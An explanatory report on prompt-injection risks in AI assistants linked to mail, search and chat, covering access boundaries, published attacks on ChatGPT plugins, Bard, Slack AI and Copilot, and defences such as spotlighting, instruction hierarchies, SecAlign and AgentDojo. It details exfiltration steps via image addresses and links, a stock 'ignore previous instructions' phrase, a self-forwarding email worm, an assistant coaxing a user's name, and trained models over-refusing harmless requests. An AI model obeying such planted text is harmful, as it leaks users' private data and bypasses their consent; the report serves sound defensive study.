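# Security risks of AI assistants that span search, email and social platforms

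## Access boundaries and how an AI assistant crosses them

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting one small piece at a time. It answers a user's requests using the user's own data or outside content. If it also takes actions, such as sending mail or opening web pages, people usually call it an agent. Companies have put assistants into search engines, mailboxes, office suites, browsers and social networks, and one assistant often has permission to work in several of them at once. An assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and the web can plan a trip from a one-sentence request, but the same access lets a single program read strangers' text, read private documents and send messages.

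Older software kept data separate with access boundaries, which are software-enforced rules about which party may read or change which data. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed input to the system or get data out of it. Assistants run on top of operating systems, browsers and cloud services that still enforce access boundaries, but an attack on an assistant can succeed without breaking any of them.

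### Four older boundaries

The access control list is the simplest of these boundaries. Saltzer (1975) defined it as a list of "principals that are authorized to have access to some object", where a principal is a person or program that the system can identify. The *access control list* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds that the list may state what kind of access each party has. A payroll file's list might allow Ana to read and write the file and Ben only to read it, with nobody else listed. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system looks up the account the program is running under and grants or refuses the request based on the list. The system checks only identity, not why Ben's program wants the payroll file or whether Ben knows that it does.

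A browser runs programs written by strangers, often while the user's bank is open in another tab, so it needs a rule that limits which data those programs can read. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) describes the rule browsers had by then converged on, called the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly the combination of a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number. If two pages have the same origin, their scripts may read each other's data. If any of the three parts differs, the browser generally blocks this access.

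Browsers restrict sending less than reading. A page may send requests to other origins and display images from them, and Barth notes that a browser that blocked such requests would stop its users from following links. This difference matters for assistants because loading an image sends its address, including any data written into it, to the server that hosts the image. An image address can therefore serve as an exit, a route by which data can reach an outsider.

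Browsers also grant content authority based on its type. An image has none, whereas an HTML document has the full authority of its origin. A website that carelessly includes visitors' text in its own pages can give a visitor that authority, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. Some early browsers tried to track tainted data and stop it from leaving, but according to Barth those models proved hard to implement at the time. The models are related to information-flow control, which labels data by origin and permitted readers.

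OAuth deals with the case in which one service needs to get at a user's data in another. In the example that Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, uses, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth she would give the printing service her password. The service would have to store it, would gain access to far more than the photos, and would keep that access until she changed the password, which would lock out every other service to which she had given it. With OAuth the transaction goes as follows:

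1. The printing service sends her to a server that the photo site trusts.
2. She logs in there and approves the request, so that the printing service never sees her password.
3. The server issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime.
4. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos.

A token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as "read photos", and the server may grant less than the service requested. Most connectors, the links that let an assistant read from or act in another service, rely on scoped tokens. A scope limits what a program may do, but not whose wishes it carries out, so an assistant with a token for sending mail can send a message the user never wanted as easily as one she dictated.

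Cloud services add a boundary between customers. A firm that rents hosted mail or document storage shares machines, and often databases, with many other firms, called tenants. Typically the provider's software attaches a tenant identifier to every account and record, and limits each lookup to records that belong to the signed-in account's tenant. Some providers also give each tenant a separate database or separate encryption keys. If the software works, no query by an employee of one firm will return another firm's documents. But mail, calendar invitations and shared files still cross between tenants, because customers buy these services largely to exchange such items with outsiders.

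### The compiler and the billing file

Each of these checks ties a permission to an identity, such as an account, origin, token or tenant. Problems arise when one program legitimately acts for two parties. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

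1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
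3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component malfunctioned. Users were allowed to name an output file, the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the operating system made the check it was supposed to make. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. The term "confused deputy" therefore describes a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf.

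A stricter access control list would not have protected the billing file. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides that tells a slightly different version of the story, explains that the list keeps ordinary users out of the billing file but lets the compiler write to it, so the operating system allows the write. The compiler could instead have rejected file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to amend the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications later needed more than two.

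Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without permission to use the billing file would have no capability for it, so the attack could not begin. This solution requires a deputy that can keep the two references apart, which is easy enough for a compiler.

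### One context window

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an assistant as a model connected to the user by a wrapper, a piece of more or less ordinary software. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with their descriptions. The model then produces either an answer or a specially structured request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. To set up a meeting with Alice and Bob, for example, the assistant uses one tool to look up when they are free and another to create the invitation. Retrieval works in much the same way. The software searches the web, a mailbox or a file store for passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model. Because each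 tool comes with its own description, developers can add tools without changing the model, which explains how assistants have gained new abilities so quickly.

All of this material ends up in the context window, the single body of text that the model reads before it produces its next output. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the context window might hold the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's one-line request and the full text of eleven messages, two of them from people the user has never met. Developers put markers between the parts, but Rescorla considers them insufficient because the model still reads everything as one stream.

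In SQL injection, an older flaw, an attacker types database commands into a form on a web page, and a badly written site executes them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately so that the database can never interpret the entry as a command. David C, a technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, without separating data from instructions. A browser can refuse to run an image as a program because the image has a different type, but everything in a model's context window has the same type.

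An attacker can exploit this without access to the assistant by planting an instruction in content it will later read. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the assistant follows the instruction as if its user had given it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score applicants' CVs. One applicant adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He needs no access to the recruiter's system, and the victim is the recruiter, who is the model's user. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has prohibited. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

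David C suggests that engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than a database with a missing patch. The comparison with Hardy's compiler holds up to a point. The compiler mixed up its two authorities because the operating system offered no way to name them separately. Once it did, the compiler's code would reliably name the right one. A language model has no fixed code for separating its user's wishes from a stranger's, so even with two clearly labelled permissions, a sentence in an email could cause it to use the wrong one.

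The argument explains why nobody can promise that a planted instruction will fail, but it does not show how often such instructions succeed. Willison points out that models respond differently from one run to the next, so the same instruction may work once and fail the next time, and developers can reduce the odds of success. These writers also do not claim to have proved that a complete defence is impossible. David C considers it "very possible" that none will ever arrive, and Rescorla says that a robust defence may be infeasible with current model architectures, which leaves open the possibility that other architectures would allow one. For an engineer who has to decide this year what an assistant may access, the practical consequences are much the same as if a complete defence were impossible.

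The following attack gets past all four of the older boundaries. An employee's assistant has a token that lets it read company files and read and send mail. A stranger sends her an email with an instruction to find the latest price list and mail it to an outside address. Later she asks the assistant to summarize her inbox, and the model follows the stranger's instruction.

- Tenant separation let the message in, as it lets in all mail from other firms.
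- The access control list on the price list includes the employee, and the assistant works under her account.
- The OAuth token covers both reading the file and sending the mail.
- The same-origin policy governs scripts in web pages and has nothing to check here. Even if the assistant lived in her browser it would be of little help, since an agent of that kind operates the browser, in Rescorla's description, as if it were the user at the keyboard.

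The price list is lost even though every check gives the right result. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers, Chu (2026) attributes such harm to a combination of authorised actions rather than to any one of them. Chu also holds that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges its attack surface. This is more a premise of the survey than a measurement, but simple arithmetic lends it some support.

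### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the dangerous combination a name that has stuck, the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker might have written, and can send information out. A single tool can provide more than one of these. An email reader, for example, provides both private data and text from strangers. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offered a connector that provided all three. It used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting assistants to tools and data. The connector let an assistant read public issue reports, which anyone may file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could carry the private material out.

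Willison's evidence is a list of fourteen attacks on well-known products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web agent Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. One of those three was EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) had treated as another instance of the trifecta in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The list cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed or how many users lost anything, but it does show the same fault recurring across companies that had every chance to learn from one another. Vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, so a planted instruction could still reach the model but could no longer get data out.

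To steal data, an attacker needs an untrusted source that the assistant reads, a private store it can open, and an exit. With U sources, P stores and E exits, there are up to U × P × E attack paths. Closing exits is attractive because each closure removes up to U × P paths, and new connectors are worrying because each one can add many.

An assistant might read web pages and incoming email, have access to the user's mailbox and files, and display images from any address. An attacker can then plant instructions in two sources (web pages and email), target two stores (the mailbox and the files), and get data out through one exit (an image address), which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths. Suppose the user also connects the assistant to her company's chat service, where outsiders can post in some channels, her private messages are stored, and the assistant can post messages. This adds one source, one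 store and one exit, raising the number of paths to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

| Set-up | U | P | E | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and mail; mailbox and files; image addresses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with the chat connector | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| The same, with image addresses blocked | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with both exits closed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the chat connector created fourteen of the eighteen paths. Most of these new paths join the chat service to something the user had connected earlier. A reviewer who examined the chat connector by itself would find only one of the new paths, which runs from a stranger's post through the private messages to an outgoing post. A second connector of the same sort would bring the total to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

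These figures count possible paths, not their likelihood. Some of the eighteen may be impractical, and a single easy one can do more damage than a dozen that work once in a thousand tries. Removing every untrusted source, every private store or every exit leaves no path for data theft, however easily the model can be tricked. Blocking only one of the two exits halves the count, which still leaves nine paths open. Exits are also hard to count, let alone close. As Willison observes, a tool that can call a web service, load an image or even show the user a link to click can pass stolen information to an attacker.

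The formula covers only theft. Harmful actions such as deleting files need neither an exit nor a private store. An attacker who wants to wipe a folder needs only a source that the assistant reads and a tool that can delete, so closing every exit in the example would not reduce that danger. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. Hardy's story is another example of harm without theft, because the user who destroyed Tymshare's billing records did not have to read them.

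Even an assistant without tools can harm its user by giving a bad answer. Rescorla cites a 2025 finding that 18 scientific preprints contained hidden text meant to make any AI reviewer give a favourable report. It is unclear whether the text influenced any reviews. But the attack could work without anything leaving the reviewer's system, and a defence that only restricts what an assistant can do would not have prevented it.

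## The first assistants with access to web pages and private messages, 2023–2024

Assistants gained access to the web and to private data within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In early 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and put it in a sidebar of its Edge browser, where it could read the page the user had open. OpenAI then let other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, an early form of connector. The first dozen came from firms such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier, which makes software that passes data between other services.

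In its launch post for plugins, OpenAI reported that its testers had found ways to use unprotected plugins for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email. Its precautions relied heavily on the difference between reading and acting. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and could not submit forms. OpenAI expected this to reduce the risks without removing them. It also offered a retrieval plugin, which searched a user's files, notes and emails. OpenAI believed this plugin had no external effects, so its main concern was whether developers had the right to share the material.

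Both judgements are reasonable for a plugin that works alone. But when plugins are used together, a page fetched by one can contain instructions for using another, and a page's URL can contain the text of an email.

### Greshake's experiments

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of the attack. In its threat model, the attacker plants an instruction for someone else's assistant to find, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The attacker might put the instruction on a website and push the site up the search results, email it to someone whose assistant reads her mail, or hide it in text that a user will copy from his page and paste into the chat. None of these methods takes much skill in machine learning or knowledge of the model.

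The researchers tried the attack on their own chat application, built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned only material that the researchers had prepared, so nothing reached a real system. They also tested Bing Chat. They hid instructions in HTML comments, which a reader would not see, and opened the pages in Edge with the sidebar on. They stored these pages on their own computer to avoid planting anything on the public web.

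In one of the Bing Chat tests, the hidden instruction was to find out the user's real name. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans and his work, learned that he was a journalist, and asked whether he wrote under his real name. After he gave a name, it urged him to follow a link with a scrambled version of the name in its address. The instruction was to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and it included no suggested topics or techniques. Other instructions made Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and refuse to use *The New York Times* as a source. Microsoft's filter ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same text when it came from a page.

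The home-made application allowed more ambitious tests:

- An email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the same email to them. Any recipient with a similar assistant would have passed it on, so the message worked as a computer worm.
- A planted instruction made the assistant save part of that instruction in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the instruction took effect again.
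- Another instruction made the assistant fetch new orders from the attacker's server, which gave him a form of remote control.

These tests showed that such attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often they succeeded, which they considered difficult to do in a free-flowing conversation. They report that their instructions often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The attacks were much less effective on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, because the planted text lost most of its effect inside larger programs. The researchers could not test ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and mail, because they had no access to them.

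The 2023 preprint "Not What You've Signed Up For" described two kinds of attack that were later used against ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the first, an assistant leaks data merely by fetching a web address, which happened in an attack on ChatGPT's plugins three months after the preprint appeared. In the second, an email makes a mail assistant act against its owner, as EchoLeak did with Copilot in 2025.

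### A web page and a mail plugin, May 2023

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, opened a web page through ChatGPT and watched text on the page set off a flight search in Expedia's plugin, which he had not requested. An unwanted flight search does little damage, so he looked for a plugin with more authority and found Zapier's. Users gave it permission, typically through OAuth, to work in their mail, file storage and Slack. He sets out the attack in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog:

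1. The attacker places instructions on a web page. He need not own the page, as long as he controls some of its text.
2. The victim has ChatGPT open the page with a browsing plugin called WebPilot.
3. The text of the page enters the context window, and ChatGPT follows the instructions.
4. ChatGPT uses Zapier's plugin to fetch the victim's latest email and summarizes it in 20 words.
5. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server and has WebPilot open that address. The server receives the summary as part of the request.

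The attack entered through a web page, took data from an email, and sent it out by fetching a web address. OpenAI's restriction to GET requests would not have stopped it even if it had applied to WebPilot, because step 5 only fetches a page, which needs nothing more than a GET request. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) called it the first working theft of private data through plugins that he had seen.

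ChatGPT sometimes asked the user for permission before it acted, so Rehberger's page told it not to ask. The model itself applied this safeguard, so the same attack could override it. Zapier fixed the problem by requiring an authenticated confirmation tied to the user's identity. Rehberger stresses the authentication because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to click an ordinary confirmation link.

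The fix covered only Zapier's plugin. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes how Rehberger used a web page to take over Chat With Code, a plugin that could manage a user's software projects on GitHub. The page made the plugin turn all of the user's private projects public. The attack needed no hidden address because publishing projects was one of the plugin's normal functions.

### A shared document in Google Bard, autumn 2023

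In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot, Bard, extensions that could read a user's documents and mail. Rehberger reported an attack on these extensions to Google on 19 September and published it in November. An attacker could share an unsolicited Google Doc disguised as a notice from a legal department. The document contained instructions for Bard, when the victim used Bard on it, to copy the first 20 words of the conversation into the address of an image.

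Bard displayed images in its replies, so the victim's browser would immediately contact the address to load the picture. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because it needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. Google's content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load images, blocked Rehberger's own server. But the policy allowed every address ending in google.com, and Google lets anyone run small programs, called Apps Scripts, at such an address. *Hacking Google Bard*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how Rehberger wrote a script that copied whatever it received into one of his documents.

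Rehberger stole part of a conversation but not the victim's files. He needed ten tries to find a prompt that worked, which included examples showing Bard where to insert the stolen text. Google confirmed a fix on 19 October. Rehberger could not tell exactly what had changed, but the list of permitted addresses was the same and images still loaded, so he guessed that Google now filtered the data going into image addresses. Willison (2023), in *Hacking Google Bard*, thought such attacks were inevitable wherever private data and untrusted text came together, an early version of the idea he later named the "lethal trifecta".

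### A public message in Slack AI, August 2024

In the two earlier attacks a stranger's text came from outside. Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's chat messages, turned out to be open to an attack from within the same workspace. PromptArmor, a security company, describes it in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*:

1. A developer saves an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel of which she is the only member.
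2. The attacker, who has an account in the workspace, creates a public channel and posts a message there. No one else joins. The message tells the assistant to answer questions about the key with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to write the key into the link's address.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for her key. The search finds her note and the attacker's message, since any member may read a public channel, and puts both in the context window.
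4. Slack AI shows her the false error notice with the link.
5. She clicks the link, and the key goes to the attacker's server.

The attacker never saw the private channel and did not need to know what was in it. The developer was unlikely to notice his message. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only her own note, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second version of the attack, the user asked for her manager's messages and received a phishing link. This time Slack AI did cite the attacker's post, and PromptArmor concluded that the tool's citations were somewhat random.

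PromptArmor reported its findings to Slack on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because members can search and read public channels without joining them, and this was "intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described a way to "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It gave no details of the patch.

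Slack was right that the attack needed an account and a click, so it was narrower than the Bard attack. PromptArmor thought attackers might soon not need an account, because Slack AI began reading uploaded files on 14 August. An employee who downloaded a PDF with hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack might introduce the attack. PromptArmor had finished testing by then and did not try this.

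### Inherited permissions

Slack's first reply used an argument that several vendors relied on. If an assistant draws only on files the user may already open and shows its answer only to that user, they argued, nobody can learn anything that was previously out of reach. Slack explains in an engineering post that its assistant fetches messages under the access control list of the person asking, and that only this person sees the answer. Microsoft likewise says in its 2024 documentation that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users only data they have at least permission to view, and that it applies the same controls as the rest of Microsoft 365.

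Inherited permissions have a real advantage, because ordinary software checks a list to decide what each employee may see. An assistant with its own account and access to everything would have to make that decision itself, and a persistent employee could persuade it to disclose restricted information.

Microsoft also states that prompts and answers stay inside its service, except when Copilot uses plugins or web search. For a web search, Copilot writes a short query based on the user's request, and sometimes on company data, and sends it to Bing without the user's or the company's identifier. In Microsoft's example, an employee mentions that her firm may buy a company named Fabrikam and asks for public financial information about it. Copilot sends Bing the words "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", with no mention of a purchase. Because the language model chooses the search terms,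 the plan's confidentiality depends partly on the model.

One weakness of the argument is that it assumes permissions match what the company intended. Suppose that someone in personnel saved a salary spreadsheet under an obscure name on a site open to all staff. For years this did no harm, because a colleague would have had to know where the file was or guess the right keywords. Copilot's search uses what Microsoft calls a semantic index, which covers shared files across the organisation. It matches related words as well as exact ones, so a search for "elated" can also find "excited". An employee who asks what managers earn may now get the spreadsheet, which she already had permission to open.

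*Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, published by Petri, a trade publication for IT staff, blames file permissions rather than Copilot. It advises firms to keep Copilot out of the most sensitive areas first and then look for less obvious over-sharing, since nobody can correct every permission in an old system by hand. Microsoft likewise recommends giving employees "just enough access". This advice is sound, but it somewhat understates Copilot's role. Badly shared files had been accidentally protected because they were hard to find, and Copilot removed that protection from all of a company's badly shared files at once.

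Tighter permissions would not have protected the developer in the Slack example. Her key was already in a channel with only one member, and the assistant had to be able to read it to answer her. As with the stolen price list in the earlier example, the access check was correct but took no account of who had written the instruction. The permissions that let an assistant read a user's private data also let it read planted instructions. The developer could read the attacker's post, and the owner of a mailbox can read every email that strangers send her.

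Slack AI showed its answer only to the developer, but this did not protect the key either, because the answer contained a link that carried the key to someone else. Slack still states the permission rule on a later help page, but now also lists "guardrails" against misuse.

### One exit at a time

The usual fix was to close the exit that the researcher had used, but this gave uneven results. On 9 April 2023, Rehberger reported that image addresses could carry data out of ChatGPT, and OpenAI classed the report as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. OpenAI later added measures against data theft. When Rehberger found the same exit in a Google Cloud product, Google confirmed within 22 minutes that it would fix the flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Yet in 2024 he found that NotebookLM, a Google tool for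 questioning one's own documents, could also leak data (Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*).

The best evidence for this approach comes from Colab, Google's service for writing and running code in a browser. Rehberger reported that an attacker could use images to send data out through Colab's assistant. This was not yet dangerous, because the assistant did not read the user's notebooks, but Google closed the route anyway. When the assistant began reading notebooks months later, a planted instruction could still make it talk like a pirate, according to a post on Embrace The Red, but could no longer use images to steal data.

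Other ways to leak data came to light later. Chat services such as Slack and Discord "unfurl" links, fetching any posted address to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that an assistant tricked into posting a link could therefore leak data contained in the link's address before anyone clicked it. Developers can turn off previews for messages their programs post to Slack, but they have to know to do so. Lists of permitted addresses also kept failing as Bard's had. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email product, in which a planted instruction made it send the contents of dozens of sensitive emails to an attacker. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and Google Forms stores data sent to it in a GET request.

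The attacks of 2023 and 2024 were demonstrations by researchers, not known thefts. They don't show how often a planted instruction succeeds against an assistant in 2026, because OpenAI has since withdrawn plugins, Google has renamed Bard to Gemini, and the models involved are several generations old.

Greshake and colleagues had already compared the repair of individual flaws to a game of whack-a-mole. One alternative was to remove instructions from retrieved text before the assistant read it, but they thought a filter capable of recognising a disguised instruction might also follow it, while a simpler filter might miss it. In one test, they encoded an instruction in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and told Bing Chat to decode it. Bing Chat did so and carried out the instruction. They expected that future models might decode such text without being told to.

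## Training and filtering models against planted instructions, 2024–2026

Blocking individual routes for leaking data did not make the model any harder to trick. From 2024, researchers worked on training models to ignore planted instructions and on filters to catch those instructions first. Such defenses, if they worked, would protect an assistant whatever connectors it had. They would also prevent harms that don't involve leaking data, such as a deleted folder or a biased review.

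### Marking a stranger's text

The cheapest method changes only the text that goes into the context window. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper from Microsoft, describe three versions:

- **Delimiting.** The software puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted document, and the developer's instructions tell the model never to obey anything between the two symbols.
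- **Datamarking.** The software replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding.** The software converts the document into Base64 or a similar code, which the model decodes as it reads.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing a version of an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. The attack success rate was the share of documents for which the model replied with the keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without any defence, the rate was about 60%. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made little difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. The rates for question answering were slightly higher, at 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

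When given encoded text, GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes and did much worse at ordinary language tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4. They advise against delimiting altogether, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer chose can type the closing symbol and continue writing outside the marked area.

Tests that check for a keyword in the model's output are easy to score, but printing a keyword is very different from leaking a price list. It is also not certain why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email that inserts a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. Further tests suggested that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to act on them. According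 to the paper, it would therefore probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, the markers did less than their inventors had hoped to help the model recognize whose text it was reading.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Spotlighting relies on the model to obey one more instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools, including web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits the higher ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar when the customer tells it to forget its instructions.

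For planted instructions on web pages the training went as follows:

1. The researchers took examples of a model searching the web to answer a question, along with the correct answers.
2. A second model, which they had rewarded for confusing the first, wrote instructions into the search results.
3. They trained the first model to give the original answer, as if it had never seen the added text.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools. Compared with a copy trained without examples of this ranking, the model was more robust on every main test, by as much as 63%. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including instructions returned by tools other than the browser. Training worked much better than describing the ranking to the model.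 The main side effect was that the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. This rule is crude because users sometimes want an assistant to follow such instructions, as when they ask it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. The researchers planned to refine the rule, and wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

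According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers now deliberately train models to follow labels that rank messages by sender, and ordinary training conversations reinforce the habit because the model almost always obeys the developer's message in them. An attack called ChatInject exploits this by wrapping planted text in imitation labels, so that a tool's output looks like a message from a higher-ranked sender. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily.

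### StruQ and SecAlign

Two academic systems come closer to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end that puts the instruction and the data in separate fields marked with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot insert them. The developers train the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction hidden in the data field, so that it learns to ignore such instructions. Unlike a database, the model still processes both fields as one stream, and only its training makes it treat them differently.

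*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate fields but changes the training. The developers prepare two answers for each poisoned input. If the user wants a product review summarized and the review contains an instruction to print a certain word, the preferred answer is the summary and the rejected answer is the word. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. The strongest attack the developers tried succeeded 8% of the time. In a later version, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the hidden instruction appears at random positions in the data, and both the preferred and the rejected answers are the model's own earlier responses, which keeps the training from changing much else about the model. The defence requires no extra computation after training.

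Some of the evidence for these systems came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model produce a chosen output. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) report that GCG succeeds about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign. They argue that this shows GCG's weakness more than SecAlign's strength. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 10^125 possible strings of 25 tokens. GCG changes its string one token at a time, using the model's internal gradients to guess which replacements will help. They found that, on average, these guesses did hardly better than an unguided search.

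Their own attack targets attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It searches for tokens that concentrate the model's attention on the planted instruction rather than the rest of the context window. It succeeded 75% of the time against a version of Mistral with SecAlign's training and 57% of the time against a similarly trained Llama-3. These attacks used 25 added tokens, compared with 20 in the original tests, and longer strings raised the success rate to as much as 80%.

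The attacker in these experiments has the model's weights and knows the whole context window, which Pandya and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually has neither the weights nor that knowledge, so the result applies most directly to products built on openly released models. It still removes one reason to trust the low numbers. The researchers add that an attacker could use more than 25 tokens, since an email or web page can hold thousands.

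### AgentDojo and the cost of a detector

Replying with a keyword is a poor stand-in for misusing a mailbox. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test in which a model does realistic work with tools. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel agency), filled with invented emails, files and accounts. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to a stranger. The test pairs every task with every goal in the same setting:

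| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each AgentDojo test case plants an instruction somewhere the model has to look to do the user's task. Ordinary code then checks whether the money moved or the email went out. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too. AgentDojo measures how many tasks a model completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first two measures matter because a model could block every attack by refusing every task. Later versions contain more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

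In a 2024 benchmark, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because a weak model that falls for a planted instruction may then fail to carry it out. A detector for planted instructions reduced the attacks' success rate to 8%.

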